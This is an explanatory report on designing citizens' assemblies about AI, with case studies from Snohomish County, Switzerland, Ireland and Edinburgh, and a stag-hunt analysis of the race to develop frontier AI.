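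Opinion quotas are easier to cheat than quotas on age. An activist who guessed that her side was over-represented among the volunteers could improve her chances of being selected by claiming to be undecided. Organisers can reduce this risk by asking about opinions before they announce the quotas.

### Why small expert groups need another way in

A lottery represents large groups well but usually leaves out very small ones. Suppose that one adult in 1,000 maintains open-source software. A random group of 40 would have only about a 4% chance (1 − 0.999<sup>40</sup>) of including at least one maintainer. A group of 108, the size of Climate Assembly UK, would have about a 10% chance, and an assembly would need almost 700 members for an even chance. People who work full-time on AI safety are probably rarer still.

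A quota for maintainers wouldn't solve this. If EPFL's 177 volunteers had been a random sample of adults, the chance that they included even one maintainer would have been about 16%. Maintainers might be more likely than others to volunteer for an assembly on AI, but organisers can't rely on that.

DemocracyNext advises organisers against inviting a few maintainers directly, because members who skip the lottery may feel they are there only to speak for their group. A maintainer chosen by lottery would be free to vote as a parent or a patient, and would have no duty to defend open source. Small expert groups therefore need a role other than ordinary membership.

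### Four roles for advocates

Advocates can take part in four main ways. Lightbody and Roberts (2019), in *Experts*, similarly distinguish experts who advise from experts who provide evidence.

| Role | What the advocate can affect | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness | What members hear | Members can question the advocate openly | The advocate may be gone when members start drafting |
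| Member of the oversight board | The question, the choice of witnesses and the fairness of the process | The advocate can object to a bias before it does any harm | A few organisations may control which views members hear |
| Reviewer of briefing papers | The facts and options in the information kit | Experts catch mistakes at little cost | Members may never learn what the reviewers disagreed about |
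| Voting member of a mixed body | The recommendations | Advocates may help to carry out a result they voted for | Advocates may dominate, and may not be free to change their minds |

Kahane and colleagues give good reasons for involving organised groups. These groups know the history of a policy and are more likely than newcomers to notice a slanted question or a missing option. They can also help a recommendation become law, or block it. Ordinary members are freer to change their minds, but they depend on the materials and experts the organisers provide. An oversight board that includes advocates could make up for this weakness without giving them a vote.

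The case for a mixed body is weaker. A representative of MIRI or the Linux Foundation answers to an organisation, and would find it hard to abandon its position even if another member made a good argument against it. Kahane and colleagues also cite Carolyn Hendriks, a political scientist who studied how interest groups regard citizens' forums, to warn that one group could reframe the discussion to suit itself.

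Even a few advocates could affect the vote. With a 75% threshold, 11 people can block a recommendation in an assembly of 40 citizens. If four safety advocates and four open-source developers joined as voting members, blocking a recommendation would take 13 of the 48 votes, so either group could block one with the support of only nine citizens.

Mixed bodies make more sense when the participants must carry out the plan together. Kahane and colleagues give citizen task forces and scenario workshops as examples. Governments can also consult the two kinds of participant separately, as Canada did when a national health care commission engaged Aboriginal groups alongside a process for other citizens. For open-weight models, volunteer developers could first hold their own meeting and send the assembly a joint statement, which would give members a better idea of their views than a single witness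 could.

### Who frames the question?

The wording of an assembly's question can favour one side before anyone has given evidence. For example, "How can we stop the release of dangerous AI models?" assumes that the government should stop some releases, and "How can we protect open AI from overregulation?" assumes that overregulation is the problem. The RSA, a British charity, recommends a short question that is neither too broad nor too narrow, can't be answered with yes or no, and involves real trade-offs. It also suggests testing the wording on residents and politicians.

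The committees asked Climate Assembly UK how the country should meet its existing target of net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. Taking the target as given would have frustrated both people who wanted to move faster and people who opposed it. But members could add recommendations of their own, and Climate Assembly UK reports that they considered two proposals for an earlier date. Both failed, with slightly more members against them than for them and the rest undecided.

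*Climate change, net zero and the many assemblies of citizens*, from the British energy research centre UKERC, warns that official assemblies can miss questions that people ask when they organise themselves. Citizen-led groups often choose different timescales, for example, or define the problem to include emissions from imported goods. Similarly, an official assembly on open weights might ask only about rules for developers, while a volunteer group might ask why so few companies can afford to train large models.

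### How hard is it to find balanced witnesses?

*Experts and evidence in deliberation* (Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues, 2020) compares three citizens' juries on wind farms in Scotland with nine other projects on energy and the environment. Each Scottish jury was supposed to hear one neutral witness, two supporters of wind farms and two opponents. The organisers approached 25 people to find the seven witnesses they needed across the three juries. One of the seven was a member of the board overseeing the project, because nobody else was available. The organisers had invited several women, but none could attend.

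None of the projects paid its witnesses for their time. This favours people whose employers will pay them to attend, such as company lobbyists, over volunteer developers, who might have to take a day off work. Five of the seven Scottish witnesses thought payment was inappropriate or unnecessary, and one said it would compromise the witness's position. But a modest standard fee for anyone whose employer isn't paying them to attend wouldn't depend on what the witness said.

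The neutral witness caused problems too. Jurors found his introduction helpful, but they and the other witnesses doubted that he was neutral, and nobody was there to argue with him. An introduction can be more influential than an advocate's speech, because members may take it as fact.

EPFL's assembly carried a similar risk. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, which organised and helped fund the event, gave the introductory talk, which covered open models and Swiss AI projects. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. They also recommended lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL among their examples. They might well have done so even if someone else had given the talk. Still, an organiser that could benefit from the recommendations should have an outsider give the introduction.

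Roberts and colleagues rank ways of choosing witnesses by how much control the members have. They consider it best for members to name the witnesses themselves and worst for the authority to recommend them. But members new to the subject may not know whom to ask for, or may choose people who agree with them. A good compromise is to let members choose from a long list. In 2016 an Australian jury on nuclear power chose its witnesses from 85 people who had sent evidence to an official inquiry. A larger jury later that year had 200 candidates. A group of stakeholders had suggested 160 of them, and the jurors had suggested the other 40.

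### How many sides are there, and should they get equal time?

All the witnesses whom Roberts and colleagues interviewed disliked the format of one speaker for and one against. Most thought it too simple for a subject with more than two sides. It would suit open-weight models particularly badly, because MIRI's advice would differ from that of a safety group that accepts open release after testing, and Meta's from that of a volunteer who maintains a small project. With one speaker per side, organisers would have to choose which of these people to leave out.

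DemocracyNext recommends giving every witness the same amount of time. This is fair to the witnesses but can mislead the members. If 90 out of 100 specialists accept a claim and 10 reject it, and organisers invite one person from each side, members may conclude that specialists are evenly divided. But if organisers divide the time 90 to 10, the minority might be right and have too little time to explain why.

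It helps to separate facts from values. Safety advocates and open-source developers largely agree that nobody can recall published weights and that fine-tuning can remove safeguards. They could summarise these points jointly so that witnesses don't have to spend time on them. When specialists disagree about a fact, such as how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon, organisers could tell members roughly how many specialists hold each view and let both sides explain their reasons. Giving each side equal time is most appropriate for questions of value, such as how much risk is acceptable in return for more competition, because expertise doesn't settle them.

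### How much do witnesses influence members?

Roberts and colleagues cite research finding that the information members receive affects their opinions more than anything else in the process. That makes the choice of witnesses very important, but members don't necessarily believe whatever they hear. In Scotland the jurors questioned the witnesses closely, mostly about facts, and when they talked it over later they tried to work out why the witnesses disagreed.

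The witnesses had a lower opinion of the jurors. Four of the seven doubted that jurors could learn much in the time available. The witnesses also tended to think their own evidence was sound and other people's was not. Three wanted organisers to check the evidence beforehand, but none of the three had sent in their slides early when asked. An assembly on AI could require witnesses to submit their slides early in order to speak, and let opposing witnesses attach short corrections.

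How witnesses speak can matter as well as what they say, because people often judge evidence by how much they trust the speaker. Roberts and colleagues recommend teaching members how to assess evidence before the first witness speaks. They also found that organisers rarely invite people to talk about their own experience. Several witnesses thought the sessions would have been better with someone who lived near a wind farm, though others thought such people were unqualified.

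On average, members of EPFL's assembly viewed AI more favourably afterwards than before. The speakers, the other members or four days of thinking about AI may have caused the change. EPFL's report doesn't describe a comparison group that would help to separate these explanations. Organisers could learn more by surveying members after each session and asking volunteers who weren't selected the same questions.

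### Consensus conferences and GM Nation

From 1987 the Danish Board of Technology held consensus conferences, an early method for involving the public in decisions about technology. Each had around fifteen members of the public, who spent two weekends learning about a subject and writing questions for experts. They also had a say in which experts to invite. The experts answered in public over several days, and the group then wrote a report.

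This gave lay members unusual control over the framing, since advocates had to answer the members' questions and couldn't just give a prepared speech. But fifteen people are too few to reflect a country accurately, and newcomers to AI might not think to ask about fine-tuning. An oversight board could suggest topics the members had missed, while leaving them free to ignore the suggestions.

Britain tried a much more open approach in 2003 with GM Nation, a public debate on whether farmers should grow genetically modified crops commercially. *Science policy and society* (Gaskell, 2004) reports that its official aim was to inform the government about public opinion, "particularly at the grass roots level". A minister told Parliament that a board independent of the government was running the debate, and that everyone at the meetings could fill in a feedback form (Hansard, 2003).

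Coghlan reported in *UK public strongly rejects GM foods* that at least 8,000 people had attended more than 600 meetings, and that the debate's organisers had received 1,200 letters. Responses overwhelmingly opposed GM crops. However, FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) reported that the official evaluators concluded the debate had overestimated how strongly the public was opposed.

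The most likely explanation is that people with strong opinions were more willing to spend an evening at a meeting about GM crops. GM Nation drew about 200 times as many people as EPFL's assembly, but higher attendance doesn't correct for this bias. The meetings showed that many people cared deeply, which politicians have good reason to want to know, but they were a poor guide to what the average person thought. Open meetings on AI would have the same weakness, since either safety campaigners or users of open models could fill the halls.

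Critics could also complain about the board's membership, which included the Five Year Freeze, a group that wanted to keep GM crops off the market. GMWatch's *GM debate results due/Public still have no appetite for GM food* carried the group's statement welcoming the results on the day they came out. An oversight board should include people who disagree with the government, so this isn't evidence of bias, but anyone who disliked the result could point to a board member who had welcomed it. A board can protect itself by including both opponents and supporters, and by publishing the reasons for its decisions before it knows the result.

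Tom Horlick-Jones, who led the evaluation, said such debates "need careful design, they need not to be rushed" and probably need a little more money.

### A sample plan for an assembly on open-weight models

Suppose a national government asked 40 randomly chosen people, "What, if anything, should the government require before a developer publishes the weights of a highly capable AI model?" The words "if anything" let members decide against new rules. Members could also add recommendations outside the question, as in Climate Assembly UK, so MIRI could argue that rules on release are not enough, and open-source developers could ask for public computing power.

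The table lists twelve suggested witnesses. Members should be able to replace some of them with others from a longer list and add more after the first weekend.

| Session | Witness | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| How open models work | A researcher who tests safeguards on open-weight models | Can show what fine-tuning does to a model's refusals |
| How open models work | An engineer from a nonprofit that builds open models, such as EleutherAI | Shares the introduction, so that no single "neutral" speaker controls it |
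| Who benefits | A volunteer who maintains a small open-source AI project | Knows which duties an unpaid team could carry out |
| Who benefits | Someone from a hospital or university that has adapted an open model | Can describe practical benefits and what a closed model would cost |
| Who benefits | A company that publishes large models, such as Meta or Mistral | Would have to follow most of the rules |
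| What could go wrong | A biosecurity specialist with no ties to an AI company | Can judge claims about pandemics without a commercial interest |
| What could go wrong | Someone who supports victims of fake nude images | Knows about harm from models far below the frontier |
| What could go wrong | A cybersecurity specialist who uses open models | Can explain what defenders would lose under strict rules |
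| What to do | MIRI | Makes the case for the strictest limits |
| What to do | A safety advocate who accepts open release after testing | Shows that safety advocates disagree with one another |
| What to do | A researcher who studies marginal risk | Argues that restrictions need evidence of added harm |
| What to do | A company that keeps its best models closed, such as Anthropic | Has experience of safety testing and a commercial interest that members should question |

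The four witnesses in the last session should have equal time, because they are mainly arguing about what the government ought to do. The specialists on biological weapons and cybersecurity should say where their colleagues disagree with them. If recruitment is as hard as it was in Scotland, the organisers will need to approach about 43 people to find twelve.

The oversight board needs enough knowledge to spot a bias, but neither group of advocates should control it.

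| Board member | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|
| A retired judge as chair, with no money from AI companies or either group | Can settle disputes credibly |
| An academic who studies citizens' assemblies | Knows how organisers can influence members by accident |
| A statistician | Can check the invitations, quotas and lottery |
| A safety advocate | Can notice when the briefing papers leave out a serious risk |
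| A developer from a noncommercial open-source project | Can notice when a proposal assumes control that developers don't have |
| Someone from a civil-rights or consumer group | Cares about harms that neither group of advocates may put first |
| One politician from the government and one from the opposition | Make it more likely that the authority will act on the report after an election |

No AI company has a seat on this board. Companies could still send witnesses and correct factual mistakes in the information kit, as long as the organisers published the companies' comments. A company might object that the board includes its critics but not its defenders. The noncommercial developer would share only some of its concerns, so the chair should let companies challenge the witness list in writing before the first session.

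The safety advocate and the open-source developer shouldn't also be witnesses, because they would then help judge whether their own evidence was fair. Each should disclose who funds their organisation. If they can't agree on a passage in the information kit, the organisers should print both versions and let the members question someone from each side.

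## What have citizens' assemblies on AI recommended, and has anyone acted on it?

Citizens' assemblies on AI have so far mostly been about public services, health care, jobs and education, and none seems to have been held on whether developers should publish powerful open-weight models. Their members generally wanted human control of important decisions and an independent body to check AI systems. Ireland later adopted a measure that one of these groups had asked for, but there is little evidence that it did so because of the group.

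The table compares three recent assemblies with a one-day event in Edinburgh that had a different design.

| | Snohomish County, Washington | French-speaking Switzerland | Ireland | Edinburgh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May–June 2026 | November 2025 | September–December 2024 | March 2026 |
| Convener and funder | The county council backed it, the nonprofit Civic Genius ran it, and five foundations paid | EPFL AI Center, with the University of Geneva; EPFL and the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz paid | IPPOSI, a platform for patient groups, science and industry | University of Edinburgh |
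| Subject | The county government's use of AI | AI in society | Whether to use more AI in health care | Scottish and UK plans for AI |
| Participants | 40 recruited, 29 finished | 40 | 24 | 99 |
| Selection | Lottery after 15,000 letters | Lottery after 7,000 letters | Lottery among 371 applicants | People from government, the health service, finance, universities, civil society and the wider public |
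| Time | Three weekends, about 40 hours | Two weekends | Six online sessions and a weekend | One day |
| Result | 35 recommendations | 20 proposals | 25 recommendations | A report to the Scottish and UK governments |
| Official response | The council received the report and had agreed to reply | No authority had promised one | Pending in February 2025; a health AI strategy followed in 2026 | None announced |

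### What the members asked for

Members of the Snohomish assembly wanted county staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). They also wanted humans to make all final decisions, and residents to have legal recourse if their data leaks. A "human oversight board" of technical experts, residents and county employees would classify each AI system by risk and plan its audits.

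Each recommendation needed 80% support. Barrett and Greene's *A NEW WAY TO HEAR FROM THE PUBLIC* reports unanimous support for only one, that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to a problem. Seven others got more than 95%, so at most one of the 29 people disagreed with each.

The members were less united about jobs. A proposal that the county use AI as a tool for employees, not to replace whole departments or types of job, got 79% of the vote. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 votes, one short of the 24 it needed. It still went into the final report, in a separate category for proposals that more than half of the members supported.

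The Swiss proposals were more ambitious. Members asked for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical practice, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also wanted a label for work made by humans, and a right for authors to refuse to let AI use their work. The EPFL AI Center counts 20 proposals, though the English version of its report numbers only 19. The report doesn't give vote counts, so readers can't tell by what margin the levy passed.

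Ireland's jury wanted a statutory regulator for AI in health care that could license systems and impose penalties. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* reports that it also asked for a separate commissioner to handle complaints, and for contingency plans in case AI systems fail. But the jurors endorsed the early use of low-risk tools under human supervision, according to TechCentral.ie's *Citizens jury calls for regulation in AI for healthcare* (2025).

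The jurors voted on a five-point scale: love it, like it, live with it, lament it or loathe it. A recommendation passed if at least 80% chose one of the first three (Saintraint, 2025, *IPPOSI Citizens’ Jury on AI in Healthcare*). A proposal could therefore pass even if most jurors would only live with it, so the Irish 80% threshold is easier to reach than the one in Snohomish.

Some of these demands didn't need an assembly. In the survey EPFL ran beforehand, 90% of the 734 respondents thought AI systems should always tell users that they are dealing with a machine, and 70% wanted the authorities to regulate AI development strictly. Deliberation is more useful when people have to settle details. In Snohomish, one group proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, and others thought 5% was more appropriate. People could have said in a survey that they want accurate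 systems, but they probably wouldn't have debated the acceptable error rate.

### How the questions narrowed the answers

The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* describes the assembly's task as considering how the county should use AI "to make services more effective and efficient". This wording assumes that the county should use AI. Hillary Moralez, a member who had hoped to "just stop everything", told KNKX she had come to understand that this was "completely not an option". She may have changed her mind for good reasons, since she also said she had learned how AI could help with services such as translation, but the task excluded her original position before she heard any evidence.

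The members also learned that the county was already using AI, including Microsoft Copilot, cameras that read licence plates, and a program that suggests questions for emergency-call operators to ask. One member asked, with an expletive, "Why are we here if they're already using this?"

Jessica Rhodes, another member, complained that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centres. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, replied that they had to protect everyone's time and focus on what the county directly controls. That rule is sensible, but the county does have some control over data centres, since the same council paused their development for at least six months in June 2026 (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*). KNKX lists environmental impacts among the themes of the 35 recommendations, but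 Rhodes and a few others also wrote a separate list in their spare time, which the facilitators eventually agreed to add as an appendix.

An earlier Australian jury had a more open question. *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care* reports that in 2023 the jury's 30 members considered under which circumstances, "if any", health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease, so they could have answered "none".

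The Swiss members had the most freedom, since they chose their own issues. By the end of the first weekend they had eight groups of issues, which they cut to five by merging some and dropping one as a separate theme. Choosing the issues left them only one day to write proposals on subjects ranging from unemployment insurance to cybercrime, and several of the proposals are vague.

### Did safety advocates or open-source developers give evidence?

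None of the witnesses named in accounts of the three assemblies represented a safety organisation or an open-source project. The Snohomish members heard from university researchers, a law professor, a city council member who also works for Dell, and Al Hleileh, who runs the government-procurement company Civic Marketplace. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* identifies another speaker as Erna Solberg, a former prime minister of Norway, who Youngblood said "happened to be in town".

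In Switzerland the named speakers were Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, two members of the national parliament, and Olga Baranova of CH++, a group that works on technology and politics. The Irish jury's witnesses came from health care, ethics, technology and patient advocacy. These lists are incomplete, and an academic may share safety advocates' concerns or publish open-source software, but nobody appears to have been invited to speak for safety advocates or open-source developers.

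For Snohomish this was mostly reasonable. A county deciding whether staff may draft emails with a chatbot doesn't need to hear MIRI's case for halting AI development. But an open-source developer could have been useful. Hleileh recalled that members asked what happens to their data when an AI supplier is sold. One answer is to run an open-weight model on the county's own computers, so no supplier holds the data. That might have been too expensive or difficult, but a developer could have helped members judge that.

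The absence of safety advocates mattered more in Switzerland, where the subject was broad enough to include severe risks. In EPFL's survey, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 59% were as concerned about job losses. The assembly made work one of its five issues, but none of its proposals deals with losing control of advanced AI. Members came closest in the preamble, where they ask for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own. They also wanted a federal task force on cybercrime, but didn't single out attacks on critical infrastructure.

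The members may have discussed catastrophic risks and decided that other problems were more urgent, or perhaps nobody explained what a small country could do about them. EPFL published the members' conclusions but no record of their discussions, so it is impossible to tell.

The Swiss also came closest to discussing open release, in a proposal on research funding. It names Apertus, a language model that EPFL and other Swiss public institutions published in 2025 with its weights and training code. Open-source developers could fairly call this support for an open model, though the members didn't say whether they valued Apertus because it was open, because it was Swiss, or because Salathé's talk had covered open models.

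The assemblies in Snohomish and Ireland considered harm from AI in public services, such as a wrong decision about a resident or a failed system in a hospital. These harms can be serious for the people affected, but they differ from the large-scale harms that safety advocates worry about. Neither assembly's known recommendations address open release.

### Edinburgh's stakeholder assembly

Edinburgh's event in March 2026 brought together stakeholders and some members of the wider public. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that the 99 participants included people from central and local government, the National Health Service (NHS), finance, universities and civil society.

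In a single day, they produced proposals that were more technical than most newcomers could have managed. They wanted private companies to meet a legal test of public benefit before using NHS Scotland data. They also asked for clearer rules on who is liable when a clinical decision that relied on AI harms a patient, and for data-centre developers to set up trusts that benefit local communities.

These people's agreement can't be treated as the considered view of the public, because the organisers invited many of them because of where they worked. Some of their institutions also stood to gain. For example, the event's report calls for long-term funding for the national supercomputer, which the University of Edinburgh hosts. EPFL had a similar conflict of interest, but the members of its assembly were selected by lottery, regardless of employer.

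The participants asked the UK government to set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI and society, so they apparently didn't see themselves as a substitute for the public either.

The published summary doesn't name any safety organisation or open-source project among the participants, and its recommendations don't mention frontier models or open weights. Inviting stakeholders instead of randomly chosen citizens therefore wasn't enough to bring in either group's main concerns. The organisers would also have had to choose a subject that involved those concerns.

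### Earlier panels and who set their questions

The People's Panel on AI followed a series of talks held around the UK government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for communities to have more say over data, recruited the panel's 11 members from the public. The panel called for a global body on AI that would include citizens. But it was not part of the summit, and governments had already chosen the summit's subject, the risks of frontier AI.

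Belgium held a larger panel in early 2024, while it chaired the Council of the European Union. Sixty randomly chosen people met over three weekends to discuss the EU's approach to AI. The Belgian government set the subject, so it had some reason to listen, but EU negotiators had already agreed on the main content of the AI Act in December 2023, two months before the panel first met.

Meta has used a similar method to get advice on its products. In October 2023 it worked with Stanford University on a "community forum" of 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Meta helped set the questions, which were about how chatbots should behave towards their users. Three months earlier, it had published the weights of its Llama 2 model. Asking the forum whether Meta should do so again would have been more important, though much less convenient for the company.

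Local authorities have also held assemblies on AI. *The Liverpool City Region Residents’ Assembly on Data and Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Rempel, Leeming and colleagues, 2025) documents one in England.

### Has anyone acted on the recommendations?

Members of Snohomish County's assembly had the firmest promise of a response. The county council voted 3–1 in 2025 to use an assembly, and HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026) said the council was expected to explain which proposals it would or wouldn't adopt, and why. Members presented their report on 8 July 2026. Richmond's *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* (2026) reported that the council recognised their work, but recognition doesn't commit the council to anything.

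Jared Mead, one of the two council members who had championed the assembly, said the council probably couldn't adopt everything, but that he would be disappointed if his colleagues just filed the recommendations away (Sanford 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*). New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, the announcement of an online discussion that November, describes the 35 recommendations but doesn't mention the council adopting any.

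Four months is a short time for a county to write new rules, and the council also planned public hearings. Companies and county staff can argue for changes at that stage, so the final rules may differ a good deal from what the assembly recommended.

The county may also have made adoption harder by keeping its own staff away from the assembly. A spokesperson told KNKX that this was to protect the assembly's independence. Several assembly members were unhappy about it, as was Nate Nehring, the other council member behind the project, who had recommended sending people from the IT department. Staff could have answered questions as witnesses. Because the members wrote rules for county staff without hearing from them, the council may now discover practical problems that an IT manager could have pointed out in May.

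The council approved the pause on data centres about two weeks before the assembly members presented their report, so the pause shouldn't count as the assembly's achievement. Some council members may have heard about the assembly members' concerns earlier, but many other residents could have raised the same ones.

No public authority commissioned the Swiss assembly, so no government had to reply. EPFL says the next steps are to publicise the proposals and explore how to use them in later debates. The two members of parliament who spoke to the assembly could take up some of its ideas, but creating a federal office or a new levy would need far more support than theirs.

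Ireland is the best case of a government apparently doing what an assembly asked. The jury wanted a national strategy on AI in health care by 2026, and sent an open letter to two ministers in February 2025. The health minister launched one on 11 March 2026, according to *Launch of AI For Care 2026-2030, first national AI strategy for healthcare*, from the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health services.

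The jury may have had some influence on the strategy. Richard Greene, the HSE's chief clinical information officer, sat on the panel that oversaw the jury and welcomed its emphasis on keeping people at the heart of health care. At the strategy's launch, he promised to use AI to enable health professionals, not replace them. This is close to what the jury had said, but nearly everyone in health care says the same about AI.

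The Irish government gave another explanation. Its press release, *Minister for Health publishes Ireland's first national AI for Care Strategy*, says the strategy fulfils a commitment in the coalition's programme to use AI to modernise health care. The coalition parties published that programme in January 2025, a month before the jury's report came out. The release credits "patients and other stakeholders" with helping to develop the strategy but doesn't mention the jury. It also doesn't announce the regulator or the commissioner, the jury's two most demanding requests. It relies instead on the EU's AI Act and on guidance from an existing health authority.

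### Ireland's call for a national assembly

An Irish parliamentary committee on AI has twice recommended a national citizens' assembly. The proposal first appeared among 85 recommendations in an interim report, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. A government can easily overlook one item in a list that long. The committee repeated the proposal in its second interim report, in June 2026.

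James Geoghegan, the committee's vice-chair, belongs to Fine Gael, one of the parties in the governing coalition. In the Fine Gael press statement *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he said that earlier assemblies had "generated real momentum for action" on difficult subjects and that the changes AI would bring justified another. The government had not agreed to hold one when he made the statement.

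Geoghegan wanted the assembly to cover "Artificial Intelligence (AI), Digitalisation and Technology", and gave jobs and children's online safety as reasons for holding it. Members could spend all their time on those two subjects and never discuss frontier models. Safety advocates and open-source developers who want the assembly to consider their dispute would need to ask for that before the government writes the question.

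### How reliable is the evidence?

The three assemblies ended with 93 members in total, fewer than attended the one-day event in Edinburgh. In Snohomish, eight of the 40 people recruited didn't come on the first day, and three more left before the end. The organisers paid each member $500 and provided childcare, but the people who dropped out may still have been busier or less interested in AI than those who stayed.

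In a group of 29, chance also affects which proposals pass. If 80% of residents would support a proposal after the same three weekends, a random group would still reject it about 54% of the time, because a proposal needs 24 votes to pass. If 70% would support it, the group would pass it only about 9% of the time. The 35 recommendations that passed are therefore probably popular, as long as the group was representative. But the failure of the proposal about replacing departments is weak evidence of what the county's residents want.

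Much of the information about these assemblies comes from people who were involved in them. EPFL wrote the report on its own assembly. FIDE North America, which specialises in such assemblies, advised on the design of the Snohomish assembly and was due to evaluate the result. KNKX's reporter spoke to the members about his own earlier investigation of AI in local government, which Youngblood credited with starting the project. Barrett and Greene wrote their account in partnership with Civic Marketplace, whose chief executive was one of the speakers. These ties don't make the reports false, and KNKX did cover the members' complaints, but nobody involved had much reason to ask whether a cheaper survey would have produced the same recommendations.

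Researchers could test that with a comparison group of similar people who answer the same questions without attending the meetings. Deliberative polling, the Stanford method that Meta used, often includes such a group, but none of the accounts of these three assemblies mentions one.

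## Should a citizens' assembly decide how fast or how openly advanced AI is developed?

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and first minister of digital affairs, want a citizens' assembly on frontier AI. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026), they argue that it could slow the development of dangerously powerful AI. The assembly's members would represent humanity's diversity, and it would be independent of frontier labs and national governments.

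*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) had already called for randomly chosen citizens to help govern AI. But by September 2026 some AI companies seemed willing to slow down. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI models to improve more slowly, and promised outside evaluators the kind of access to Anthropic's systems that employees have. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise within hours, and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Landemore and Tang published their proposal eleven days later.

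Tang doesn't want all AI to slow down. In a Japanese television interview, *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (Tang, 2026), Tang said that tools known to be safe, such as translation, should keep accelerating, and that developers should give them the computing power that would otherwise go into poorly understood systems.

### Is the AI race a stag hunt?

Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game theory problem from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They would all rather have the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will go after the hare. In AI, the stag is development slow enough to be made safe, and the hare is a temporary lead over one's rivals.

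Suppose there are two labs, and the numbers show how much each outcome is worth to one of them.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Lab races** | 2 | 2 |

If the lab thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 2. The lab should therefore hold back if *p* is more than one half, even if it is selfish and nobody threatens it. But if both labs are already racing, neither gains by stopping alone, so the race can continue even though both would prefer to end it.

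More competitors make this harder. A lab with five rivals needs a better than even chance that all five will hold back. If their decisions are independent, it has to be about 87% sure that each one will hold back.

Landemore and Tang see one stag hunt among the labs and another between Washington and Beijing. American labs and officials argue against binding rules by saying that China will win if the United States slows down, so ending the international race would remove their main argument.

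In the table, a lab gains nothing extra by racing while its rival holds back. If racing alone is worth 3 instead, the lab must be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back for restraint to be the better choice. If racing alone is worth 5, more than joint restraint, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The lab then does better by racing whatever its rival does, getting 5 instead of 4 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 0 if it doesn't. Assurance fails in this case, because a lab with proof that its rival has slowed down can win by racing.

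Whether the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is. Suppose that racing alone is worth 5 if it goes well and −20 if it ends in catastrophe, and that joint restraint is worth 4. Racing alone is then worth more on average than joint restraint only if a lab puts the chance of catastrophe below 4%. At 1%, racing alone is worth 4.75, so the lab is in a prisoner's dilemma. At 10%, it is worth 2.5, so the lab is in a stag hunt.

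People in the real race disagree by at least that much. *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown that same month because "whoever wins AI, wins". An assembly that reassured Trump about China's behaviour probably wouldn't change his mind unless something else convinced him of the danger.

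The three chief executives' statements are weak evidence of a stag hunt. A company that planned to race would also have reason to praise restraint, because it would want its rivals to slow down. The promise to admit evaluators is better evidence because it places a burden on the companies. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, disagrees with Landemore and Tang, writing that financial and political incentives push everyone towards acceleration.

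Tang's own article from eight days before the joint proposal also relies less on trust. In it, Tang warns that under voluntary pledges "whoever stops first lets an unconstrained rival pull ahead", and calls for shared rules like the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Such rules could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If racing alone is worth 5 and joint restraint is worth 4, a penalty of more than 1 makes racing alone worth less than joint restraint. But somebody has to impose the penalty, and Landemore and Tang hoped that assurance would make coercion unnecessary.

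### What would an assembly add to inspections?

If the race is a stag hunt, each side needs more confidence that the others will cooperate. Landemore and Tang think this takes verification and a witness whom all sides believe. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could check whether a lab was keeping to an agreed pace. But the labs would engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves, so a competitor would have reason to doubt the results, and a rival government would have even more.

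For example, suppose a lab thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is holding back, and a favourable inspection would raise this to 80% if the lab trusted it completely. Holding back would then be worth 3.2 instead of 1.6. But if the lab thinks there is only a 20% chance that the inspectors are honest, its confidence rises to just 48%, and it should keep racing.

Members chosen by lottery would have less reason than a lab's own evaluators to hide bad news. But being chosen by lottery wouldn't enable them to detect a secret training run, so they would still depend on technical inspectors. The assembly could make inspections more credible by choosing the inspectors, approving the thresholds and publishing the findings.

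It's less clear that the American and Chinese governments would both trust the assembly. If it matched the world's population, about 17 of every 100 members would come from China and 4 from the United States. American officials might object to those numbers, or doubt that the Chinese members could speak freely.

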